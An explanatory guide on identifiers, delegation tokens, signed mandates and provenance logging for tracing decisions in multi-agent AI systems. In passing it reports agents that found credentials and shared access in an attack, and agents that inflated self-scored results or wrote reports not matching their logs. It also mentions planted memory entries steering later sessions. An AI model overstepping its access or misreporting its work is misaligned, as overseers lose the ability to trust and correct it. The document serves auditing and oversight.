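A company that gives each of its agents a code, as trading firms do for their algorithms, first has to decide what the code refers to. "Payment agent" could mean a product the company bought, a job within the invoice system, or the copy of the program that was running when the payment was made. An investigator usually needs to know which copy was running, because two copies with the same name may have used different models or followed different instructions.

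### What an agent's identifier must fix

The identifier can be a short string, provided that it leads to a record of five things:

- the operator, meaning the organisation that configured the agent
- the agent's role, such as document reader or payment agent
- the instance, meaning the copy of the agent that took part in the run
- the version of the model
- the version of the instructions.

The versions of the model and the instructions matter because an agent can change while its name stays the same. If the model vendor released an update on Monday and the wrong payment went out on Tuesday, the investigator needs to know which version of the model the document reader was using. For the instructions, the company can record a hash, a short code that a program computes from the text and that changes when someone edits it. A hash shows that the instructions changed but not how, so the company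 also has to keep each version.

Surapani and colleagues would record more, including the agent's tools, its memory and data sources, whether it may create sub-agents, and when it needs a person's approval. The tools are probably the most important of these, because an agent the company approved to read a calendar may later gain access to payments without anyone changing its code. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, uses the term "identity drift" when an agent's capabilities change but its trust and authorisation levels do not, according to Biometric Update's trade press report *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. To detect drift, an investigator needs the list of tools the agent had during the run, which may differ from the current one.

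The record also has to outlast the agent, because the company may have replaced the payment agent by the time the supplier complains. Surapani and colleagues suggest giving each agent one of four states (registered, active, suspended or retired), so that a company can withdraw an agent's permissions without deleting its history.

### One identity per product, role or instance

| One identity for each | Example | What an investigator can tell apart | Main drawback |
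|---|---|---|---|
| Product | invoice-system | The invoice system and the company's other software | All four agents look the same |
| Role | payment-agent | The payment agent and the document reader | Two payment agents running at once look the same |
| Instance | payment-agent-0412 | Every running copy | The company has to issue and retire far more identities |

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group, requires organisations to treat agents as distinct identities, each with its own lifecycle, governance and accountability. This rules out a single identity for the whole invoice system but leaves open whether two copies of the payment agent count as one agent or two.

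A role is usually enough for setting permissions, since every copy of the payment agent needs the same ones, but tracing requires knowing which copy acted. Suppose the orchestrator starts three payment agents to get through a long list, and someone edits the instructions after the first has started. An investigator who knows only the role can't tell whether the faulty payment came from the old instructions or the new ones. It makes sense to attach permissions to the role and record the instance in every log entry.

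When a sub-agent exists for only a few seconds, the orchestrator's software can build its name from the run, the creating agent and a counter, for example "run-7731/orchestrator-1/payment-3". An investigator can then see from the name which agent created the sub-agent, even after the sub-agent has shut down.

A name reliably identifies an agent only if a credential backs it. SPIFFE, a framework for giving cryptographic identities to running programs, is one way to issue such credentials automatically. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping this starting credential separate from any permission to act. The credential proves which program is running, and the program gets authority to pay only after a check of the user, the policy and the proposed payment. Each new copy of the program should also get its own key, because copies that share a key can't be told apart.

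### Why a shared credential destroys attribution

When all four agents share a service account, the company can still write "payment agent" in its own log, but nothing in the bank's log confirms that entry. An investigator may be able to show that only the payment agent was running then, but other people and programs may also have known the account's secret.

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by NIST, the US standards agency, explains that an API key (a fixed secret that software sends with each request) does not prove identity, because any person or program that has the key can use it. The post adds that companies often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. An investigator then can't rule out that a clerk, another program or a thief used the key.

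Letting an agent log in as a person causes a different problem, because the log then attributes the agent's actions to that person. The finance manager would appear to have entered the EUR 48,200 payment herself. If she denied it, the company could not prove that she had entered it, and a manager who really had entered a payment could deny it just as easily. Non-repudiation is the security term for being able to prove that someone took an action even if they deny it.

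Giving each agent its own credentials helps show which agent acted only if the agents don't share them. Biometric Update reports that in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found working credentials and shared access information with one another. NIST recommends tokens that expire quickly and work only with a private key, so that a copied token is of little use alone. Logs of calls made with these tokens are much better evidence of who made each call, although an attacker who controls an agent may also be able to use its key.

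### NIST's unfinished work

NIST does not yet have a finished guide to agent identity for companies to follow. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked for comments in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* on basic questions, such as which details an agent's identity must include, whether those details should be fixed or change with the task, and how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

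In September NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October it published ten principles in a post titled *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Under these principles, organisations should give every agent an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and should be able to trace it to whoever launched it. They should keep its access minimal, temporary and revocable, and record its actions in a tamper-evident log that the agent cannot alter.

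NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't yet satisfy all ten principles. Its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments in mid-November. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) The project is due to end with a practice guide containing example systems built from commercial products. Until then the principles are useful as a checklist, but when a vendor claims to follow them, a buyer still knows little about which parts the product implements.

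### From the manager's grant to the payment agent's token

The project draws heavily on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give software limited access to a service without handing over a password. The software receives a token, which it presents with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is an extension that lets software swap one token for another. It suits a chain of agents because the new token can grant less access than the old one.

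In the invoice run, authority could pass like this:

1. The finance manager signs in and authorises the orchestrator. The company's token service issues a token for reading the inbox, reading purchase orders and paying matching invoices of up to EUR 50,000.
2. The orchestrator sends the token service this token and another that identifies the payment agent. It asks for a new token that permits only payments.
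3. The token service checks both tokens against its rules. The manager's token may contain a "may_act" field that identifies who is allowed to act for her, and the service can refuse anyone else.
4. The token service issues the narrower token, which the payment agent presents with its payment instruction.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-token-service",
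  "aud": "bank-payment-interface",
  "sub": "finance-manager-017",
  "client_id": "invoice-system",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "supplier_payment",
      "currency": "EUR",
      "max_amount": "50000.00",
      "condition": "invoice_matches_order"
    }
  ],
  "iat": 1789030800,
  "exp": 1789031100,
  "jti": "token-5526",
  "trace_id": "run-7731",
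  "act": {
    "sub": "run-7731/orchestrator-1/payment-3",
    "act": {
      "sub": "run-7731/orchestrator-1"
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| iss, aud | The service that issued the token, and the service that should accept it |
| sub | The person whose authority the agent is using |
| client_id | The software as registered with the token service |
| scope, authorization_details | The permitted operation and its limits |
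| iat, exp | The times of issue and expiry, here five minutes apart |
| jti | The token's own identifier |
| trace_id | The run (a field the company added, not part of the standard) |
| act | The agent now acting, with the previous agent nested inside |

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes the split between "sub", "client_id" and "act". Without such a rule, companies may use the same fields differently, and an investigator may mistake a product's name for an agent's. The "authorization_details" field comes from another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, and is needed because an ordinary scope such as "payments.create" contains no amount or condition.

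The bank can enforce these limits only if its system can interpret them. If the bank accepts only its own credentials, the company can put a gateway in front of the bank interface, check the token there, and store the token's contents with the payment record. The company should not store the token in usable form, because anyone who can read the record might be able to use it.

RFC 8693 also permits impersonation, in which the new token contains no "act" field. A service that receives such a token could not distinguish the payment agent from the manager. A company that wants traceable agents has to configure its token service to issue delegation tokens, because a service can support the standard without issuing them.

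The "act" field covers only the path of authority, so the document reader and the checker don't appear in the token. An investigator could not find the email from the token, even if the token were perfect.

### What the token does not guarantee about earlier agents

Under RFC 8693, a service that receives the token must base its access decision only on the main fields and the current agent. Earlier agents are listed for information only, so the bank may log the orchestrator's name but may not refuse the payment because of it. A company that wants to block payments that passed through an untrusted agent must apply that rule before the token service issues the token.

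The history in the token is also weaker evidence than it looks. The token service usually signs the finished token, which lets others detect later changes, but RFC 8693 does not require each agent to sign its own step. If the service checked the two incoming tokens separately but not whether they belonged together, a compromised agent could combine tokens from different tasks and obtain a validly signed token describing a handover that never happened.

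The standard also does not guarantee that the list of agents is complete. It allows nesting but does not require a token service to keep every earlier agent. When the same agent exchanges a token several times, one service may list it repeatedly and another may merge the entries, and the standard does not specify which is correct. An investigator who counts handovers from the nesting could therefore get the wrong number.

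*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and validate the chain of actors across token exchanges. A June version distinguishes profiles by how much of the chain they disclose, such as all of it, a subset, or only the current actor. Companies may want to hide part of a chain because it reveals their suppliers or internal structure, but an investigator then needs another way to obtain the hidden part.

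These are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the OAuth standards. They are intended to become standards but are not standards yet, and they expire unless renewed. The April version of McGuinness's proposal was due to expire on 1 November 2026, and the June version from Prasad and colleagues on 17 December. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor which version it implements and whether other products can read the result.

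In the meantime, the company can log every exchange at its own token service. Each entry should contain the identifiers of the old and new tokens, both agents, the permissions before and after, and the time. An investigator can then rebuild the chain without relying on the nested names. This works within one company, but to trace the chain into a second company, that company's token service would have to keep and share the same information.

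### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, uses mandates, which are statements signed with a cryptographic key, to record what a buyer authorised. Anyone who trusts the key can check that its holder approved the text and that nobody has changed it since.

The first version of AP2 has three kinds of mandate. An intent mandate describes what the agent may buy and sets limits, such as a maximum price and an expiry time. A cart mandate lists the exact goods, the price and the merchant. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

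Under AP2, a buyer who is present signs a cart mandate after seeing the final purchase, while a buyer who is away signs an intent mandate beforehand and the agent buys something within its limits. The cart mandate is much stronger evidence because it covers the actual purchase. With an intent mandate, someone still has to judge whether the purchase fits the description. AP2 partly addresses this by including the agent's restatement of the request, so the buyer can correct a misunderstanding before signing.

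Rival protocols record other information, which is not a substitute for the buyer's signed instruction. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe also published in September 2025, can give a merchant a payment token that works only for that merchant and up to a set amount, so its records show the limits on a payment. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, has agents sign their requests so that merchants can recognise them, and its records show which agent approached the merchant.

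AP2 was designed for shopping, but the company in the invoice example could borrow the idea. If the finance manager had signed a list that included EUR 48,200 and the new account number, the company would have good evidence that she had approved that payment. If she had signed only "invoices that match an order", her signature would add little evidence beyond the token. A signature from the supplier would also help, provided the company already knew the supplier's key, because a thief can sign an invoice with his own key.

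### A permission that is valid but not what the person meant

The authority record for the EUR 48,200 payment would look faultless, because no field in the token can show that the manager did not mean to pay a stranger. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity verification company iProov, described the general problem at a 2026 conference. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports his concern about agents that can show a valid login although nobody has verified the person's specific intent.

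Problems start when someone translates an ordinary-language instruction into permissions. Surapani and colleagues propose an "authorization envelope", a structured grant that limits the operations, objects, recipients, time window and number of further delegations. An envelope for the invoice run would have a field for recipients, and whoever filled it in would have to decide whether to allow a new account for a known supplier.

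The translation can be wrong, especially if a language model does it. The company should therefore keep the manager's exact words, the structured grant, and the name or version of whatever translated one into the other. If the manager wrote "existing accounts only" and the grant lacks that limit, the translation failed. If neither contains the limit, the company has to look at its payment policy or at how it trains managers to instruct agents. The company needs the original wording to tell these two cases apart.

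A token may also still be valid after the manager has cancelled the task or the agents have finished it, so it may permit a payment the manager no longer wants. Logging the task's state at the time of payment would reveal this, but logging only the token's expiry time would not.

### Many small actions that together exceed the grant

Suppose the manager authorises payments of up to EUR 100,000 in total for the week, and the orchestrator starts three payment agents. Each gets a token with a limit of EUR 50,000 per payment. If each agent makes three payments of EUR 20,000, all nine pass the per-payment check, but they total EUR 180,000.

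The bank's log would contain nine acceptable payments, and so would the agents' own logs. Someone can detect the excess only by adding up the payments made under the same grant, which requires every entry to include the grant's identifier. A trace identifier isn't always enough, because the agents may spend one weekly grant over several runs.

Preventing overspending is harder than finding it afterwards. A token's contents are fixed, so it can't track what other agents have spent. The company needs one service that keeps the running total and reserves an amount before each payment. Each decision record should include the remaining balance. The service must also recognise retries. If the bank accepts a payment but its reply gets lost, the agent may send the instruction again. Giving both messages the same request number lets every system involved treat them as one payment.

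Combined spending is easy to limit because amounts of money can be added up. Surapani and colleagues are more concerned with information. An assistant allowed to read a person's calendar, location, email and contacts could combine them to infer a relationship that no single source disclosed. The access log would show four permitted readings but might not record the inference. The researchers consider limits on combined use one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation, and there is no agreed unit for measuring the combined use of information.

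### An approval given without reading

Companies often respond to these problems by asking a person to confirm the agent's actions. *Back to the Future* warns that frequent requests train people to click "allow" to keep the work moving. Attackers already exploit the same habit by sending login prompts until the victim accepts one. If the finance manager approves 60 payments in five minutes, the log will contain 60 human approvals, but it would be hard to argue that she considered each one.

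A log entry such as "approved by finance manager, 10:42" proves very little unless someone can later establish what she was shown. For the invoice, the screen should have displayed the amount, the supplier, the new account number and the one on file, with a note that the two numbers differed and that the new one came from an email. The supplier's name alone would not have alerted her. The company should keep the exact contents of that screen with her answer.

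Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* gives an example of a narrow approval. An employee asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. The assistant shows her the request it will submit, and when she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action. The approval works once and expires if nobody uses it. A request for a different dashboard needs a new confirmation.

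The agent must not be able to give the approval itself. An agent that controls the manager's browser might be able to press the approval button, and the log would look the same as if she had pressed it. For risky actions, the article recommends requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a biometric check or a passkey (a login credential held on the person's device) that the person has to confirm by touch.

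None of this proves that the manager read the screen. The time between display and answer, and the number of requests that day, give some indication. An approval after two seconds suggests that she did not compare two account numbers, but an approval after two minutes could mean that she was away from the screen. It is better to ask less often. Surapani and colleagues would use logging and narrow tokens for low-risk reading, automatic checks at the receiving service for medium-risk operations, and a person's approval for high-risk ones such as payments. Approving every payment would still mean too many requests at a company that pays hundreds of invoices, so it might ask only about new accounts and unusually large amounts.

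### Who made a sub-agent's decision?

Even with all these records, the company needs a rule for whose name goes in the decision record when a sub-agent makes a choice. It could assign the choice to the agent that called the sub-agent, or according to the grant under which the sub-agent was working.

Assigning responsibility for a sub-agent's actions to its caller is simple, because there is always a caller, and it is usually still there after a short-lived sub-agent has gone. The rule also gives whoever runs the orchestrator a reason to choose sub-agents carefully and pass every limit on to them. It is especially appealing when a company sells the orchestrator as a finished product, because the customer may not know that any sub-agents exist.

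The drawback of this rule is that it attributes every mistake to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator told the payment agent to pay account A and the payment agent paid account B, the record would still name the orchestrator, and the company might fix the wrong program. The rule also doesn't specify whether an action in a long chain should be attributed to the immediate caller or the top caller. Attributing it to the top caller gives much the same result as giving the whole product one identity.

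Under the other rule, each handover creates a grant that defines what the sub-agent may decide. If the sub-agent stays within the grant, the choice is its own, but whoever set the limits remains responsible for them. If it exceeds the grant, the record shows this, and the investigator can ask why the controls allowed it. This distinguishes a sub-agent that disobeyed from one that received too much authority. The rule also works better between companies, because each can show what it granted or accepted.

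This rule depends on grants precise enough to compare with actions. "Handle the supplier's invoice" would be too vague. A company would have to create the grant in a fixed format instead of relying on the message between the agents, which may leave out the limits. The extra work may not be justified for a sub-agent that only summarises a document.

Whether the invoice payment was authorised depends on how the grant was worded. If the grant covers "paying matched invoices up to EUR 50,000", the payment agent stayed within it, and the fault lies partly with whoever left the account out of the grant. If the company treats "use a new account for an existing supplier" as a separate decision that needs its own grant, no agent had permission to make it. The missing grant would then have been visible beforehand, and a gateway could have stopped the payment.

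Recording both the caller and the grant is therefore safer for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse. For everything else, logging the caller's identifier adds almost no overhead and at least leads the investigator to the next agent up the chain.

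## Recording the data and reasons behind a decision

The authority record for the EUR 48,200 payment leads back to the finance manager, but not to the email with the new account number. To find the email, an investigator needs a second record, showing what information each agent had when it acted and where that information came from.

### What each agent saw

A model works only from what the agent's software gives it, which may differ from what the company has on file. The document reader might have received the body of the email without the sender's full address, or only the first pages of a long attachment. The company should therefore store the input as the model received it, after any shortening or conversion, and link it to the original.

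The details depend on the type of input:

- For a document, the company should store the version the agent read, because someone may later edit or replace the file.
- For a tool result, it should store the whole reply and the time. Suppose a clerk enters the new account in the supplier file a week after the payment. An investigator who opens the file after that will find that the payment matches it.
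- For a memory entry, it should store the text as it stood when the agent read it, with the entry's identifier.
- For a message from another agent, it should store both what the sender wrote and what the recipient received. If the document reader's message contained a warning and the payment agent's copy did not, the warning disappeared on the way.

The company can store the input itself or only its hash. A hash takes up very little space, but it can only confirm that a surviving copy is the one the agent saw. If the accounts inbox deletes messages after 14 days, the hash of the fraudulent email will be useless when the supplier complains in the third week. The copy also has to match exactly, so if a mail program changes the line breaks when it exports a message, the exported copy will have a different hash even though the wording is the same. A hash is also poor protection for short, predictable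 content, because anyone with a list of suppliers' account numbers can hash each one and look for a match.

| Method | What an investigator can do later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Store the content | Read what the agent read | Takes space and may expose confidential data |
| Store only a hash | Check whether a surviving copy is the right one | Useless if no exact copy survives |
| Store the content once and put its hash in each log entry | Read the content and check that it is the right version | If someone deletes the content, the hashes lead nowhere |

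The combined method is usually best. If three agents read the same email, the company keeps one copy and three short references to it. A hash alone is enough for documents that another system reliably keeps unchanged for as long as the company keeps the log, such as signed contracts in an archive. Tool results and messages between agents often exist nowhere else, so the company has to store their content.

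### Connecting the inputs to the payment

Stored inputs are of limited use unless they are linked to the actions that followed. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, released PROV, a general model for such links. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, so the supplier file would be one entity before the clerk's edit and another after it. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, so the finance manager, the company and the four AI systems are all agents in PROV.

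The invoice run would look like this as a PROV graph:

| Activity | Responsible agent | Entities it used | Entity it generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Document reader | Email with the invoice | Invoice data, including the account number |
| Compare with the order | Checker | Invoice data, purchase order | A "match" result |
| Select invoices to pay | Orchestrator | Manager's instruction, invoice data, "match" result | Message to the payment agent |
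| Pay | Payment agent | Message from the orchestrator | Payment instruction for EUR 48,200 |

Derivation links and delegation links complete the graph. Derivation links connect the account number in the payment instruction back to the orchestrator's message, then to the invoice data, and then to the email. Delegation links connect the payment agent to the orchestrator and the orchestrator to the manager. An investigator can follow the derivation links back from the payment to the email, or forward from the email to any other payment that used the same account number.

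The supplier file does not appear in the graph. If the company's software logs every read, this means no agent looked up the account on file. If the logging is incomplete, an agent may have looked it up without leaving an entry.

Moreau and Missier point out that an activity may use one thing and generate another without the second deriving from the first. For example, the payment agent may read six invoices before it makes one payment, and five of the account numbers then have nothing to do with that payment. PROV does not specify how to establish a derivation, so the company has to decide. For payments, it should record a source for each field, because a single derivation link from the email to the payment would not show whether the email supplied the amount, the account number or both.

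The documentation for prov, a software library for PROV records, describes a record as someone's account of what happened, not an absolute truth. A company and its vendor could keep conflicting records of the same agent run, and both would be valid PROV.

### Adding model calls to the graph

PROV predates AI agents built on language models and has no specific way to represent a prompt or a model's response. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to include both. Each call to a model is an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model, with its provider and settings, and generates a response. Each use of a tool is another activity, linked to the model calls that informed it.

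With these additions, the first row of the invoice graph would contain the prompt with the email's text and the response with the extracted account number. An investigator could compare the two to see whether the model had copied the number correctly. If the email contained the right account number and the model changed a digit, the problem would be a model error rather than fraud.

Souza and colleagues built the extension into Flowcept, an open-source program. Once a developer adds one line of code above each tool and puts a wrapper around the model, Flowcept records inputs and outputs automatically. The researchers tried it on a workflow for a metal 3D printer. After each layer, a simulation scores the options for the next one, and an agent chooses one based partly on its earlier choices, so one mistake can affect many layers. The graph let the researchers trace a choice back to the first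 sensor reading, retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, and list the later layers it had affected.

This demonstration used a workflow that imitated the printer's, because the live connection was still under development. Souza and colleagues do not report how complete the records were or how much recording slowed the system. Their first version records only an agent's identifier and name, although the model can hold more. The company in the invoice example would itself have to add the versions of the agent's instructions and tools.

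### Influence and support need different evidence

In Wang and colleagues' terms, the email influenced the payment but did not support it. Their survey also covers how to establish each. A log can show that the payment agent used a message, but even a more detailed log can't establish whether the message made a difference or justified the payment. To show that it made a difference, someone has to run the step again with a different account number in the message, or track the data through the system. To decide whether the email justified the payment, someone has to judge its content.

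Wang and colleagues therefore want each link in a record to carry a label for how it came about:

| Label | How the link came about | Example from the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented | The software recorded it during the run | The payment agent used the orchestrator's message |
| Inferred | A person or program worked it out later | Without the email, the money would have gone to the old account |
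| Declared | The agent claimed it | "The supplier has confirmed the new account" |

For a system that auditors must be able to check, they recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun steps and on people who judge, by agreed rules, whether the evidence supports a decision. Logging every word the model processes would cost more and would provide neither the ability to rerun steps nor the people to judge the evidence.

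This seems right for payments, but a company can also decide in advance what counts as support in some cases. It could decide that only a call to a phone number already on file can confirm a new account. The record of each payment would then need two fields for the account number, one for its source and one for its confirmation. For the EUR 48,200 payment, the source would be the email and the confirmation field would be empty. A gateway could have refused the payment because of the empty field alone.

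Few existing systems would give the company all of this. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works, 24 of them from 2026, and found three gaps:

- Few systems combine detailed provenance with several of its uses, such as checking claims, finding faults, blocking unsafe actions and recovering from errors.
- None of the benchmarks in their 25-entry catalogue tests the whole chain, from evidence and tool results through memory to the final action and recovery.
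- The descriptions of the systems rarely mention protection against later changes to the records.

The survey started from 15 works and followed citations in both directions, so it may have missed systems, particularly commercial ones that nobody has written a paper about. No independent second person checked the classifications. Seventeen of the 71 works had not been peer reviewed, and many of these concern logging and enforcement during a run, where the gaps are largest.

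### Working out the source afterwards

If nobody recorded the links, software can try to infer them from the stored history. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, September 2026) tested this. Its premise is that one action can have several sources, depending on the question. When an agent cancels a flight booking, for example, its permission to cancel may come from the airline's policy, while the booking number came from the customer. The system therefore takes the history, the action and a question in ordinary language. It has to find the step where the answer originated and the later steps that carried it to the action.

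The benchmark contains 1,396 questions about recorded runs in simulated settings such as customer service. A typical run has about 23 steps before the action. A language model proposed the answers and people checked them. At least one of two reviewers questioned 246 of the answers because another step was also a plausible source.

The method uses small models whose internal values are public, so it doesn't need access to the model that acted. For a question about an account number, it would work roughly like this:

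1. The software writes an alternative action that does not commit to the account number.
2. A small model reads the history and chooses between the real action and the alternative.
3. The software calculates how strongly that choice responds to small changes in each token (a word or part of a word) in the history. This sensitivity is *a*.
4. It also measures how similar each token is to the words of the question. This similarity is *R*.
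5. Each token gets the score *a* × exp(*R*/τ), where τ is a setting that controls how much the similarity counts.
6. The software adds up the scores in each step and divides by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long steps have less of an advantage.

Three small models each rank the steps this way. If all three rank the same step first, the system chooses it. Otherwise, another small model picks from the top three steps on each list.

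On Liu and colleagues' 1,041 held-out test questions, the system found the right source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the general models they compared it with, found it 60.4% of the time when asked directly. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, and excluding the disputed questions narrows the lead to 2.5 percentage points (70.4% against 67.9%). The comparison left out the newest models. Both systems recovered the exact set of intermediate steps only about 30% of the time.

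The new system took 7.4 seconds per question on one graphics processor, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 14.1 seconds and GPT-4.1, the fastest commercial model in the test, took 10.5. These times are only roughly comparable because the commercial models ran on their providers' hardware. The small models have no per-question charge, which would matter to a company that wanted to check thousands of actions.

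The averages hide large differences between types of question:

| Question about the action | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed it? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Which earlier failure led to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Where did a value in it come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| What led to an unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The invoice investigator needs to know where a value came from, and the new system answers this type of question worst. In 73.3% of its errors on these questions, it chose a later mention of the value. In one run, an agent found a customer's postcode in an old order at step 12 and used it at step 17 to change another order. When asked where the postcode came from, the system chose step 17. In the invoice example, the same kind of error would point the investigator to the document reader's message, and the investigator would miss the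 email.

A bank account number is long and distinctive, so if the company stored every input, an ordinary text search for the number's first appearance would probably find the email faster and more reliably than either system. Text search fails when an agent has paraphrased or summarised the information, or calculated a new value from it. Attribution software could be more useful in those cases.

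Even when their answer is correct, Liu and colleagues have traced only the visible history, not the computation inside the model that acted. They warn against using the results to assign responsibility to individuals. Finding the agent that caused a failure is a separate task with its own tests.

### When a false entry stays in memory

All the inputs in the invoice example belong to one run, but agents that share a memory can use information from runs that ended long ago. Suppose the document reader had saved the supplier's "new" account number in a note, and the payment agent had used that note in three later months. The trace of the third payment would lead back only as far as the note, because the email the note came from belongs to a different trace.

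An investigator can trace the note back to the email only if the software saves the necessary information when an agent writes the note. Wang and colleagues' list includes the source, the time, the agent that wrote the entry, the evidence for it and any later changes. The entry should also show whether the agent copied a fact, summarised several or drew its own conclusion. It makes sense to add the trace identifier of the original run. When an agent later reads the memory, the log should record its search, the entries it received and whether they were still valid.

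Summaries make it harder to trace a decision to the data behind it. Memory software often merges old entries to save space, so ten notes about a supplier may become "bank details up to date". If one of those notes was wrong, nobody can find out which one unless the merged entry lists all ten.

To correct the false entry, the company should mark it as invalid from a certain date and keep the old text. If it overwrote the account number, the earlier payments would no longer match anything in memory. With the old entry preserved, the company can search forward for every payment that used it and every other entry that an agent derived from it.

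The memory systems in the survey can all write and retrieve entries, but none fully handles conflicting entries or checks entries against evidence. Some security tools track how data influences an agent, but they follow an entry's use only during the current run and don't build up its history. A company that buys a memory system will therefore probably have to add much of this record-keeping itself.

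General accuracy tests may miss a false stored entry. An entry about one supplier affects only the runs that retrieve it, so the agents could process hundreds of other invoices correctly. Attackers can exploit the fact that entries persist between sessions, and Wang and colleagues cite several experiments in which planted entries changed what agents did in later sessions.

### What an agent's stated reasons prove

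Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the company can store that text too. For the invoice, it might read: "The supplier has confirmed its new bank details and the invoice matches the order, so I will pay." Wang and colleagues class this text as declared because it is the model's own account of its choice, not a measurement of how the model reached it. A model may cite a document that played no part in its answer, or act on a memory entry that it never mentions.

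Studies of research agents provide some evidence that their written accounts can differ from what happened. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites two such studies. Kim and colleagues examined papers that advanced agents had written on open research problems, and most of the papers reported results that did not trace back to the logs of the work. Zhong and colleagues found that agents that scored their own work inflated the results, for instance by testing on a favourable part of the data. Both studies concern reports of finished work, so they don't measure how often the reasoning before an action leaves out its real cause. But they give investigators a reason to check an agent's account against the log.

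Reasons may also be spread over several agents and people. Luthra and colleagues had a team of agents run X-ray experiments under a scientist's direction for more than 50 hours, and kept every message. A language model then linked each decision to the ideas, findings and corrections behind it, and a link counted only if two out of three checks agreed. About half of the decisions incorporated another participant's input, and 59–68% of error corrections involved more than one participant. The reasoning of the agent that took the final action would not have fully explained these decisions. The links are inferences, mostly by one model, although people and two models from another company checked some of them.

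The agent's stated reasons are still worth storing, labelled as its own statement, because an investigator can test the claims in them. If the payment agent wrote that the supplier had confirmed the account, the investigator can look for the confirmation. Its absence from a complete log would show that the statement was false, but not why the model made it. The reasons may also show that the agent misunderstood an instruction, for example by reading "up to EUR 50,000" as permission to pay any account. Rerunning the step with a clearer instruction would then help show whether the misunderstanding affected the decision. If the agent sent its reasons to another agent, the company has to keep them anyway as part of that agent's input.

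An agent's stated reasons should never count as proof that a check took place. The confirmation field for a new account should stay empty until the phone call has its own entry, whatever the agent wrote. An explanation requested three weeks later deserves even less weight, because it comes from a new run of the model, possibly a newer version, and may draw on information the agent did not have when it paid. The company can keep that explanation, dated when it was produced, but should not add it to the original decision record.

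## Building the logging system

The facts about a payment's authority and data come from different programs, so a company first has to decide where to record them. In the invoice example, the document reader's program handles the email, the token service issues the permission, and only the bank's system shows whether the money left the account.

### Where to capture events

A company can record events inside each agent's program, in the system that receives the agent's request, or at a gateway, a program between the two that calls have to pass through. Calls to the model and calls to tools usually need separate gateways.

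| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | Messages between agents, memory reads, changes to a document before the model receives it | Anything the program fails to report, for example after a crash or an attack |
| Gateway for model calls | The prompt, the response, the model requested and the model that answered | Work inside the program, and calls that bypass the gateway |
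| Gateway for tool calls | The tool, its arguments, the permission used and the reply | Where the arguments came from, and calls that bypass the gateway |
| Receiving system | The request as it arrived, and the result | Everything that happened before the request |

A company can install a gateway once instead of changing every agent. But Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, cautions that a gateway does not produce a complete trace, because planning, document searches and local tools may bypass it. The warning is more credible because Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway, although TrueFoundry also publishes software that runs agents and could fill the gap.

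In the invoice run, the model gateway would hold the email text the model received, and the tool gateway would hold the payment instruction. If the document reader's program had removed the sender's address from the email before calling the model, only that program could have recorded the removal.

The agent's program is also the least independent source of evidence about its own actions. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue that an agent's own records are useful for monitoring but cannot prove to an outsider what the agent did. They want the service that receives an agent's request to keep its own record of the request as it arrived.

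For payments, it makes sense to record events both in the agents' programs and at the tool gateway, and to compare the gateway's log with the bank's list of payments. If the payment agent's log contained the old account number and the gateway's log contained the new one, something changed the number between the agent and the gateway. The gateway should hold the only credential for the bank, because an agent with its own credential could make payments that don't appear in the gateway's log.

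### Recording before and after the action

If the gateway writes its log entry only after the bank replies, a crash between the payment and the entry leaves the payment unrecorded. A late entry also can't show that a permission check came before the payment. The log format proposed in *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) therefore labels each record as written before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems under the AI Act, the format requires one record before any action that moves money and another afterwards with the result.

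The label alone is weak evidence of when a record was written. In Sharif's worked example, a record labelled as written before a sanctions check already contains the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known at that point. A company can make the order more reliable by having the gateway forward the payment only after the log store confirms the first entry. Payments then stop whenever the log store is down, so the company has to decide which actions are worth that delay.

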